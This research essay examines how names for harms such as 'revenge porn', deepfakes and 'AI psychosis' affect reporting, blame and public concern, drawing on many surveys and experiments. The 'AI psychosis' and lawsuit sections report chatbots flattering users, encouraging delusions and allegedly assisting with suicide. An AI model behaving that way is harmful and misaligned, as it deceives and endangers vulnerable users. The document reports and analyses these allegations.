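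She then has to decide whether to blame the student who made the picture, the friends who forwarded it, the company that sold the app, or herself for posting holiday photographs. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat observed that people who blame themselves are less likely to voice a grievance, and critics of the term "revenge porn" think the word "revenge" encourages victims to blame themselves.

To make a claim, she might ask a website to remove the picture, complain to the university or go to the police. A familiar name is useful here because a police officer who recognises it may know which offence to look up.

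The number of complaints depends on all three steps. If 60 of every 100 victims recognise the injury, half of those blame somebody else, and half of those complain, there will be 15 complaints. A name that raised the 60 to 80 would increase complaints to 20, even if the people who received them treated victims no better than before.

### People without a word for a wrong

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that lacking a word for a wrong can itself be an injustice. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened and gave "personal" reasons, and the state denied her claim. Women who met to discuss cases like hers then settled on the term "sexual harassment".

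Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. A gap in a community's shared concepts makes it hard for a person to understand an important part of her life or explain it to others. The gap is unjust when it exists because people like her have had little part in shaping those concepts. Someone whose illness doctors don't yet understand also lacks an explanation, but Fricker considers that bad luck rather than injustice.

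If the student in the example has no word for what happened to her, she might tell the university that there is "an embarrassing photo" of her. The official might picture a drunken party and file the complaint under gossip. The university then has no record of such cases, so it has no reason to make a rule about them, and the next student has to explain the problem from scratch. A shared name could prevent this by helping the official understand the first complaint.

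Other philosophers, including Rebecca Mason and Gaile Pohlhaus, have objected that people in Wood's position often understand their situation well enough. Wood, for example, knew enough to leave her job. On this view, officials are the ones who lack the concept, and some of them ignore the words that victims already use. If the objection is right, campaigners should spend less effort on teaching victims a new term and more on police manuals and complaint forms. Fricker also describes a problem that a new word would not solve, in which prejudice makes listeners believe a speaker less than they should.

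Victims' testimony fits the theories. Lauren Evans, who found topless photographs of her 14-year-old self online, hated the term "revenge porn" because of what "revenge" implies about the victim, according to HuffPost UK's *'Revenge Porn' Is Not The Right Term To Describe Our Experiences*. Yiota Souras of NCMEC, the American child-protection body, told The 19th that calling any sexually explicit image pornographic affects how police, juries and doctors see the crime. American researchers who surveyed more than 3,000 adults feared that the "revenge porn" label lowers reporting, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Their worries are reasonable, but none of them had compared outcomes under different names.

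### When people call it "revenge porn"

The closest evidence on the link between naming and reporting comes from *Nonconsensual Distribution of Intimate Images* (Said and McNealey, 2022), a survey of 713 students at a university in the American Midwest. Said and McNealey showed each student one of four versions of a story about Jamie and Kris. They date for eight months and send each other nude photographs. Jamie ends the relationship, and Kris posts one of Jamie's pictures in a group chat with friends. The versions differed only in whether Jamie and Kris were men or women.

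| | Woman shared the picture | Man shared the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Called it "revenge porn" | 82% | 88% |
| Thought the victim should go to the police | 61% | 74% |
| Expected legal consequences after a report | 53% | 53% |

The victim's gender made no clear difference. In their written answers, students who read about a female offender often suggested that the pair had miscommunicated and should talk, while those who read about a male offender called for arrest, expulsion or prison.

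The difference in how often students used the name can explain at most part of why they advised fewer reports against women. They used the name 6 percentage points less often when the offender was a woman, but advised a report 13 points less often. Even if every student who used the name had advised a report and no other student had, this difference would account for only 6 of the 13 points. The offender's gender must also have affected their advice in some other way, perhaps because they thought a woman less dangerous.

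The researchers told the public that men may get less support if they don't recognise what happened to them as revenge porn. Public Health Post's *Gender Matters in 'Revenge Porn' Behaviors and Punishments* describes the finding as being about women who share pictures of men. The published percentages combine male and female victims, so they don't show that male victims fared worse.

The same survey shows how much the popular name leaves out. Of the 713 students, a quarter (178) had had an intimate picture of themselves shown, sent or posted without permission, but only 17 had had one posted online. For most victims, somebody had shown the picture to another person, for instance on a phone screen. Only 16 students had reported an incident to the police. Some of the others may not have thought that a friend showing a picture on a phone counted as "revenge porn", but they may equally have thought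 it too minor to report under any name. Victims were less likely than other students to think that a victim should go to the police, which suggests that experience mattered as well as the name.

### Who took the picture

Researchers have found a more consistent effect when they change how the picture was taken. For *Police Officer Perceptions of Non-consensual Dissemination of Intimate Images*, Zvi and Shechory-Bitton (2020) gave 145 Israeli police officers and 160 students a story about Osnat, a 30-year-old whose former boyfriend had put naked pictures of her on social media. In one version, she had taken the pictures for herself and never shown them to anyone, and he secretly copied them. In the other, he photographed her without her knowledge.

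Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the victim was entirely to blame. The average was 2.26 when Osnat had taken the pictures and 1.28 when he had. The officers blamed her about as much as the students did overall, though who took the pictures affected their ratings less. People also felt less sympathy and more anger and contempt towards Osnat when she had taken the pictures herself, although she had shared none of them.

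Participants could blame Osnat without excusing the offender. More than nine in ten thought him blameworthy and wanted him put on trial. Students were somewhat more willing to accept a minimum punishment when Osnat had taken the pictures, but the officers were not. A victim could therefore meet an officer who takes the crime seriously and still makes her feel responsible for it. Student recruiters found the officers through people they knew, so these officers may not be typical.

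A British study, *Gender differences in videoed accounts of victim blaming for revenge porn* (Attrill-Smith, Wesson and Chater, 2021), found a smaller gap. The researchers showed 342 adults videos of actors telling stories based on the experiences of celebrities. Average blame, again on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.42 for victims who had made the material themselves and 2.03 for those who had not. But when the researchers asked directly who was responsible, only 31 people chose the victim, while 269 chose the person who uploaded the material and 42 chose the website.

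The researchers took this contrast as a sign of unconscious bias, but the questions may partly explain it. One of the six statements in the blame scale was that the incident could have been prevented if the material had not been shared in the first place. Someone who didn't blame a woman for the crime could still agree with that statement if she had sent the picture to her boyfriend.

The two studies also classified similar cases differently. The Israeli researchers counted private selfies that a man had copied as "self-taken", while the British researchers counted a story about a hacker stealing private pictures from the victim's online account as "stealth-taken". An actress who told that story received an average blame score of 2.31, about the same as the 2.23 she received when she said a former partner had leaked pictures she had sent. This agrees with the Israeli result, since participants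 seem to have blamed a woman for having such pictures at all.

The British stories also differed in their wording. In the one about hidden cameras, the victim calls revenge pornography "a form of sexual assault", a phrase that appears in none of the other three. Viewers blamed her less than the victims in most of the other stories, but she had also been filmed secretly, so the study can't separate the effect of her words from the effect of the facts of her case.

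### Blame for a picture that never existed

The person in an AI-made nude ought to attract less blame, because they didn't pose for it. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues tested reactions to such pictures with 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant saw one AI-generated nude and imagined that somebody had made it by running a clothed photograph from social media through an "undressing" app, then shared it. The person in the picture was a man or a woman, and Black, East Asian or white. The instructions always used the word "deepfake".

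Neither the victim's gender nor race made a detectable difference to blame. Victims who had only posted a clothed photograph of themselves still received an average blame rating of about 2.4, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the creation of the picture. Americans blamed victims more (2.58) than Britons (2.26) or Australians (2.32) did.

Participants thought women suffered slightly more harm than men, and male participants in all three countries saw less harm than female participants did. American participants rated the harm of making the picture at 3.78 when the victim was a Black woman, 4.05 when she was East Asian and 4.11 when she was white. A better name for the offence would not obviously change these differences, since all the participants read the same name.

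People also blame victims when the abuse is not named. For *Victim-Blaming and Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, Flynn, Cama and colleagues surveyed 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand in 2019. One item, worded without "revenge" or "porn", was that a person who sends someone a nude image is "at least partly responsible if the image ends up online". Across six items of this kind, an average of 32.1% of respondents agreed at least slightly with blaming the victim.

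Flynn and colleagues also interviewed 43 people who work on such cases. One, a criminal justice worker in Scotland, compared the victim to somebody who runs into the road for a laugh and complains when a car hits her. A Scottish policy worker described the attitudes that women met from the police as "almost another level of trauma". These views concern the decision to make the picture, so a new name could weaken them only if it persuaded people that agreeing to a picture is different from agreeing to its publication.

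### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies whether the same case is called "revenge porn" or something else and compares how people treat the victim. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention* (Parton and Rogers, 2026) reviews 31 studies from five English-speaking countries. The studies used 16 terms, most often "revenge porn" (nine studies) and "image-based sexual abuse" (seven). The review covers the effects of gender, sexual orientation, the length of the relationship and who took the picture, but reports no test of the name's effect.

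Comparing the nine studies with the seven would not fill the gap, because the two groups also differ in their stories, participants and questions. The review's firmest finding is that people blame victims more when the victims made the picture themselves. It also describes research in which police blamed some victims, and others did not report because they feared being blamed.

Labels for offenders are the nearest substitute, because researchers have randomised them. McGlynn and Rackley, quoted by Legal Cheek (2017), argued that the criminal law can express condemnation and change behaviour only if the label on a crime is right. *Changing Language May Not Be Enough to Change Public Perceptions* (Robles, Cheema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label affects how people see the offender. Its 297 participants, mostly Canadians, read a notice that a man convicted of a sexual offence was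 being released into the community. The notice called him an individual who had committed a sexual offence, a "sex offender", a "rapist" or "child molester", or a "sexual sadist" or "pedophile". The notices differed only in the label and in whether the victim was an adult or a child.

The label did not detectably affect how much social distance people wanted from the man, how likely they thought he was to reoffend, whether they thought treatment would work, or how severely they would punish him. In every group, the average estimate of his chance of committing another sexual offence was between 57% and 65%. If the label had no effect, differences at least this large would occur with a probability of 0.934.

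However, the study had only about 74 people per label, which gave it a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations between two labels. In the British study, the gap in blame between self-made and other pictures was about 0.47 standard deviations. Robles and colleagues would probably have missed a label effect half that size. They also found no significant effect of the victim's age, though earlier researchers had found that people judge offences against children much more harshly. This suggests the test was not very sensitive.

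Earlier experiments on labels have had mixed results. Robles and colleagues describe one in which people who read "sex offender" supported harsher policies than people who read neutral wording, and another that found a similar effect for "pedophile". In a third, "sex offenders" and "persons with sexual convictions" produced the same reactions. One possible reason is that a label matters more when people judge a whole group than when they read about one man and his crime. If so, a new name for image abuse might affect opinions about policy without affecting how a jury sees a particular victim.

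| Study | What differed between versions | What participants read as the name |
|---|---|---|
| Said and McNealey | Gender of offender and victim | Asked whether the act was "revenge porn" |
| Zvi and Shechory-Bitton | Who took the picture | None in the story |
| Attrill-Smith and colleagues | Who took the picture, and other details of the story | "Revenge pornography" in one of the four stories |
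| Eaton and colleagues | Victim's gender and race | "Deepfake" for everyone |
| Robles and colleagues | Label for the offender, and the victim's age | Four kinds of label |

Only the last of these studies deliberately varied a name, and it was not the name of the victim or the crime. Researchers could test the effect of the crime's name inexpensively by giving the story about Osnat to three groups, calling the crime "revenge porn" in one, "image-based sexual abuse" in another and leaving it unnamed in the third. About 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

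These studies have not tested names for the person harmed either. Criminologists write of "victims", while support organisations have adopted "survivor" and "victim-survivor" to give people back a sense of power. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of how investigators handle these cases, notes that some people oppose this vocabulary because it implies helplessness and a need to be saved, and prefer words that the community has chosen. It uses "survivor" for lack of a better term. Names can also hide victims. One study in Parton and Rogers's review suggested that the word "upskirting" leaves out male victims.

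### "AI psychosis"

People who come to believe strange things after long conversations with chatbots are a harder case for the theory of naming. Some have become convinced that a chatbot is conscious, that it has chosen them for a mission, or that together they have made a great scientific discovery. In 2025 the press began to call this "AI psychosis" or "ChatGPT psychosis".

It isn't clear who coined the phrase, but the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard usually gets credit for the idea. In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Two years later, reporters and social media users spread the shorter name, which doesn't mention that these people were already prone to psychosis.

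Many clinicians dislike the term "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a group of symptoms that can include hallucinations, disordered thinking and delusions (fixed false beliefs). James MacCabe, a psychiatrist at King's College London, pointed out in *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All* (WIRED, 2025) that the reported cases mostly involve delusions alone, and suggested "AI delusional disorder". Other psychiatrists prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't commit them to a cause. Some want to keep the ordinary diagnoses and record chatbot use as a possible trigger, as they might with lost sleep or drug use. They worry that a new label suggests a new disease before anyone has shown that one exists.

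Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who treated twelve such patients in 2025, uses the phrase anyway. He explained in Business Insider that it is not a clinical term, and that "we really just don't have the words for what we're seeing". This closely resembles the gap in shared concepts that Fricker describes. By her standard, the gap was probably bad luck at first, because the harm was too new to have a name. It would become an injustice if doctors or companies kept dismissing patients' own accounts.

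Naming, blaming and claiming also work differently here. A man who believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret to him doesn't think it has injured him. His wife or parents usually have to recognise the injury first, and he may do so only after he recovers. Some former users and relatives who run support groups call the experience "spiralling", which describes what happened without diagnosing anyone.

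The phrase "AI psychosis" is ambiguous about fault. Like "asbestosis", it includes the suspected cause in the name of the illness, which helps anyone who wants to blame the manufacturer. But psychosis happens in a person's mind, so a reader could take the phrase to mean that a sick person happened to be using a chatbot. Mentally ill people had delusions about radio and television long before AI, and few people blamed the broadcasters. Nobody seems to have tested which reading is more common. "AI delusional disorder" has the same ambiguity.

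### Lawsuits and laws about chatbots

Lawyers have an interest in settling the ambiguity. In November 2025 a Wisconsin man, Jacob Irwin, sued OpenAI over months in which he came to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. His complaint described an "AI-related delusional disorder". A person who sues for an injury normally has to prove that the product caused it, so a name with "AI-related" in it helps the claimant, while the lack of any such diagnosis in the standard psychiatric manuals helps the defence. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company's formal response attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT.

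State attorneys general have applied the word "delusional" to AI answers rather than to users. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter users or mislead them about reality.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. According to an October report in Tech Policy Press, the attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped users with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

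The main accusation is that the company's assurances to its customers were misleading. Showing this is usually easier than showing that a chatbot caused a particular person's illness, so the states can largely avoid the medical argument over "AI psychosis". The word "encouraged" also covers a user who was already deluded, so the allegation would hold even if he was shown to have been ill before he used the program.

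Laws on companion chatbots regulate the operator and describe the harm more narrowly. New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This test is wider than New York's because it depends on what a system can do rather than what it is designed to do. A general assistant not sold as a companion might meet it, although the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

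| Text | Harm described | Where the wording puts the fault |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis" | An illness in the user | Unclear |
| Attorneys general's letter, 2025 | "Delusional outputs" | The product |
| State lawsuits, 2026 | Delusions, bad medical advice, suicide, violence | The company's assurances, and the product |
| New York companion law | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | An operator that lacks a procedure or fails to give notices |
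| California companion law | Suicidal thoughts, suicide and self-harm | An operator that lacks a procedure or fails to give notices |

New York's and California's laws both require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the procedure must include referral to crisis services. In New York the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while in California an injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A person suing in California would have to prove that the violation caused her injury, but she wouldn't need a name for her condition.

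Neither law mentions delusions. New York requires operators to remind every user at least every three hours that the companion is not human, and California requires similar reminders for users whom the operator knows to be minors. These reminders might help somebody who is starting to believe that the chatbot is alive, but they would do less for a man who knows it is a machine and believes it has told him the truth about the universe. In both states, operators would have to refer him to a crisis service only if he talked about hurting himself.

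## What wording experiments show about public concern

Campaigners who choose an alarming name usually hope it will worry people who have never met a victim. Carpenter's test of "killer robots" could have detected only a fairly large effect on worry, and nobody seems to have run a bigger experiment on the name of an AI harm. But researchers have varied many other words that people use about AI, and climate researchers have compared calm and alarming names for the same problem.

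### Names for the technology

In the first of their two experiments, Langer and colleagues gave each participant one of ten terms for decision-making software. The participants, most of them British, learned nothing else about the software before rating it. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar they found the software, 36% in how easily they could picture it, 18% in how capable they thought it was and 11% in how complex.

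People thought "artificial intelligence" was harder to control than a "computer program" and more human-like than most of the other terms. These effects are large partly because participants had only the word to judge by. The terms also aren't exact synonyms, since a robot has a body and a statistical model doesn't.

The same people then compared the software with a human at thirteen tasks, including forecasting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. Their ratings varied greatly by task but not detectably by the term used for the software.

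In the other experiment, people read a story about a worker called Chris. Software either chose a machine part for him to check in a factory or rated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The story called the software by one of six names, and in another version a human manager made the decision instead. People thought the decision was fairer when the software was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". But "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six names for judging Chris's calls and the worst for choosing his machine part, so no name got the best ratings for both tasks.

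Each combination of name and story had only about 44 readers, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so some of this pattern may be chance. The stories came from an earlier study, which used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues reproduced that result with "computer program" and "robot" but not with "algorithm", and concluded that the choice of word can decide whether a study replicates. That may be right, but wording can't explain why the two studies got different results for the same word.

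Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, describe two later studies of wording. One tested human-like descriptions of AI products, and the other tested calling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable". Neither found an overall effect on people's judgments. They tested different words from Langer and colleagues, so it remains uncertain whether calling software "artificial intelligence" makes people trust it less.

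### Labels on what AI makes

Several governments now require labels on AI-made pictures, video or text. In *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, Eastwood reports that researchers linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested nine possible labels on more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person was given one label and descriptions of 20 kinds of content, and judged which kinds the label fitted.

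People applied "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" mainly to content made with AI, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" mainly to content that could mislead, whether or not AI was involved. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" didn't closely match either kind of content. Translation was also a problem, because Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement.

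Most readers, then, take "deepfake" partly as an accusation. The EU's legal definition of "deep fake" can include a video of an actor whose speech a company has translated with his agreement. If the company labelled that video a "deepfake", many viewers would probably suspect a trick. The label "AI generated" would avoid that, but on a faked video of a politician's speech, it might not make viewers realise that the politician never gave the speech.

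American states have chosen different wordings for labels on political advertisements. Scott Brennen of New York University tested two of them and described the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Michigan's label describes the video as "manipulated by technical means" and depicting speech or conduct that did not occur. Florida's label discloses that the video was made wholly or partly with generative AI. Participants saw advertisements for fictional candidates, with either one of these labels or no label.

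The labels slightly lowered people's ratings of candidates who had used AI. The effect was small partly because many viewers never noticed the labels. Ratings fell for candidates of the viewer's own party or of no stated party. Viewers already rated the other party's candidates so low that a label could hardly lower those ratings further. In attack advertisements, the label hurt the attacking candidate and made no difference to the target.

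Most people who saw Michigan's label guessed that ordinary video editing was responsible, as did most who saw no label. The two states' labels differ in several words, so Brennen's comparison can't show how much the word "manipulated" contributed. The five-country study isolates the word better, and its researchers called the difference between "manipulated" and "AI manipulated" "quite striking".

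A label could also make people more worried in general. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested this in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* with 3,861 British adults. The participants came from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses and is more representative than the volunteer panels most researchers use. They read a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and half saw a notice at the end that ChatGPT had generated it.

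The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale. It also lowered people's interest in learning more about the policy, but it didn't change their support for the policy or their concern about online misinformation.

The notice had a smaller negative effect on participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which was the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had expected. When they ran the experiment in mid-2024, 53% of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. If familiarity weakens the effect, it may well be smaller now.

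Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that labeling a message as AI-written did not significantly reduce how accurate people judged it to be. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and telling people that AI had written it changed that rise by about a tenth of a point, compared with telling them nothing. The label said the message came from an "expert" AI model, which may have reassured readers whom a plain mention of ChatGPT would have put off.

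Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with pictures. Labelling AI-made pictures reduced belief in the false claims posted with them. But it also made participants more likely to believe false claims posted with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims posted with labelled AI-made pictures. They seem to have treated the label as a guide to whether the claim was true, although it only identifies the picture as AI-made.

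### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

A frightening word can also worry people about the wrong things. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes two experiments from 2020 on the effects of reading a warning about deepfakes just before watching a politician.

In one experiment, 1,396 participants watched either real footage of an actor playing a politician who wants doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine, or a deepfake of that footage. Half of each group also saw a warning that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video,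 so it made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

In the other experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched genuine footage from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. Although the warning about the technology was true, it also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share who correctly believed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

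For the real videos, the effects were about 0.5 standard deviations with the actor and 0.2 with Romney, which is large for this field. Both experiments used online volunteers and put the warning directly above the clip. A news story read the week before would probably have a weaker effect, though people may read many such stories.

People have also mistaken genuine videos for deepfakes outside the laboratory. In January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a genuine video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The officer who arrested her had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video.

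Ternovski and colleagues always used the word "deepfake", so they can't tell whether a milder term would have caused less doubt. The five-country study gives some reason to think it would have, because participants connected "deepfake" with deception. A researcher could test this by giving the same warning with "AI-altered video" in place of "deepfake".

### Human-like language, hope and alarm

Some critics object to terms such as "hallucination" for a chatbot's false answers because such words suggest that software has a mind. Hou and colleagues tested whether this language changes people's opinions. Participants read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either the models behind chatbots or recommendation systems, the software that suggests products and videos. One version described "how they think" and the other "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared participants'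 answers before and after reading on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI does harm and whether humans might lose control of it.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the results than another. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as they are if it has an effect of the size the researchers assumed. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including responsibility and loss of control. The evidence was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI would match human teachers.

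For the articles about language models alone, the evidence was also inconclusive on loss of control and on the responsibility of users and of the AI itself. So a small effect on those views is possible, but the experiment doesn't show one. It had 815 participants across all its versions, and each read the articles only once.

Of those 815 participants, 97 instead read published articles that warned of catastrophic harm from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly less positive, with a Bayes factor above 147,000. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but part of that change may be because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The warnings had no detectable effect on how people divided responsibility between users and developers.

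Readers can therefore change their minds within a single session, but the articles' claims affected them much more than whether the articles described software as if it were a person.

Bingaman and colleagues used a hopeful sentence, which they call the "social progress" frame, and a frightening one, which they call the "Pandora's box" frame. These sentences also made different claims. The researchers measured support by asking about developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. Support differed slightly between people who read the hopeful sentence and people who read the frightening one, and those who read both gave answers in between.

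Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly household robots, or evil machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no detectable difference by themselves. But support averaged 2.70 out of 4 when people saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence, and 2.22 when they saw the film villains with the frightening one. That gap is more than half a standard deviation, but chance has probably exaggerated it, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen combinations with about 120 people in each. Still, it suggests why a name like "killer robots" might have more effect than other alarming words, since readers can picture the film villains themselves.

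### Talk of extinction and present harms

Some researchers who study biased software worry that talk about AI wiping out humanity distracts the public from harm that is already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines. The other groups each saw five headlines with opening paragraphs, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

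The headlines about catastrophic risks raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February 2024 they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

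One result did fit the worry about distraction. In May 2024, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A month later, with 4,800 new participants, the difference was 0.11 in the other direction and not statistically significant.

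These experiments address the claim that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI's harms. Many critics are more concerned about institutions, which have limited time. A committee that spends a morning on runaway AI can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software. Rating scales don't reproduce this limit, because a participant can raise her score for extinction without lowering her score for biased hiring software.

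In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, on six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about human extinction did worst overall.

Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand stricter AI policy. That gives them a reason to find a message that works, but it doesn't obviously bias them against extinction, a risk they take seriously. The themes describe different harms, so their ranking is not evidence about the effect of names. One result does hint that wording matters. A single message, in which a speaker complains that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. The other two messages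 on that theme scored about average.

### Global warming, climate change and climate emergency

Climate campaigners have already tried to change public concern by renaming a problem, as people are now doing with AI harms. "Global warming" refers to rising temperatures, while "climate change" covers wider changes such as altered rainfall. Young (2025) reports that an adviser to President George W. Bush promoted "climate change" as the "less frightening" term. In 2019 the British newspaper *The Guardian* did the opposite, telling its writers to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis".

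The adviser may have been right at the time. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming vs Climate Change* (2014) reports a nationally representative experiment run in the United States in January 2014. The term "global warming" was associated with greater public understanding, stronger feelings and more support for personal and national action than "climate change".

Ten years later the advantage had gone. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, randomly gave 5,137 US residents one of five terms and asked about their concern, their sense of urgency and their willingness to act. National Observer (2024) reported the shares who were concerned:

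| Term | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| "Climate change" or "global warming" | About 70% |
| "Climate crisis" or "climate emergency" | 65% |
| "Climate justice" | 48% |

The alarming terms did not make people feel more urgency than the ordinary ones. Willingness to support climate policies or eat less red meat varied less between terms than concern did, and was also lowest for "climate justice". That term may have scored lowest partly because participants were rating a narrower problem, the unfairness of who suffers most from climate change.

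Bruine de Bruin and colleagues think familiarity explains much of the result. People who found a term unfamiliar were generally less likely to express concern or support for policies. This is a correlation, and people who care little about the climate may be less likely to have heard the newer terms. But the explanation fits the ranking, since the two oldest terms were the most familiar and the most worrying.

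If familiar terms raise more concern, a new name starts at a disadvantage. "Image-based sexual abuse" is less familiar to most people than "revenge porn", so a survey might show it raising less concern now, regardless of its effect after ten years of use. But *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (The Conversation, 2024) warns that even if the stronger climate terms become common, there is no guarantee that they will raise concern.

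Researchers have noted that Democrats once took "global warming" more seriously than "climate change", while Republicans did the reverse, and that these differences have faded. People may now treat the two terms as interchangeable. If so, the effect of a name can change over time, and a 2020 finding about "deepfake" may not hold in 2026.

### Why one change of wording does so little

Researchers use different scales, so their results are easier to compare as percentages of each scale's full range. For example, a gap of 0.163 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 4% of the range.

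| What changed | What people rated | Difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI label or no label on a persuasive message (Gallegos and colleagues) | Support for a policy | 0.1%, not significant |
| AI label or no label on a news article (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy of the article | 4% |
| Hopeful or frightening sentence about AI (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | 4–5% |
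| Headlines about catastrophe or no headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | Whether AI could cause a catastrophe | 6–7% |
| Warning or no warning above a real video (Ternovski and colleagues) | Whether the video was fake | 4% and 12% |
| Before and after reading the persuasive message (Gallegos and colleagues) | Support for a policy | 10% |

The comparison is rough because a point on one scale may not equal a point on another. But none of the shifts is enormous, and most of the larger ones came from giving people new claims or facts.

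One reason for small effects is that many people are already concerned. In August 2025, Boston University and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans whether people should be protected from the unauthorised use of their voice and likeness in AI-made replicas. According to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% of respondents agreed, including 53% who agreed strongly. Support was nearly as high among Republicans (84%) as among Democrats (90%).

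Because 84% already agreed, even a name that won over a quarter of the remaining 16% would raise support only to 88%. A survey would need nearly 1,200 people for each wording to detect that rise reliably. Similarly, labels in the political advertisements could not lower ratings much because people already had a low opinion of the other party.

The statement that 84% supported referred to "digital replicas created by AI" and did not use the word "deepfake". Another statement, that social media companies should have to remove "unauthorized deepfakes", had 81% support. The two statements propose different things, so this isn't a wording experiment, but it does show that the public can strongly support protection when the word "deepfake" isn't used.

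People may also want rules for reasons that have little to do with the name. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023 for *Support for deepfake regulation* (2025). Those who saw greater risks in deepfakes, or who trusted political institutions and journalism more, were more likely to support regulation. Most respondents thought deepfakes influenced others more than themselves, but that belief was only weakly linked to support. These are correlations, so they don't show whether a name that made deepfakes seem riskier would also raise support for regulation.

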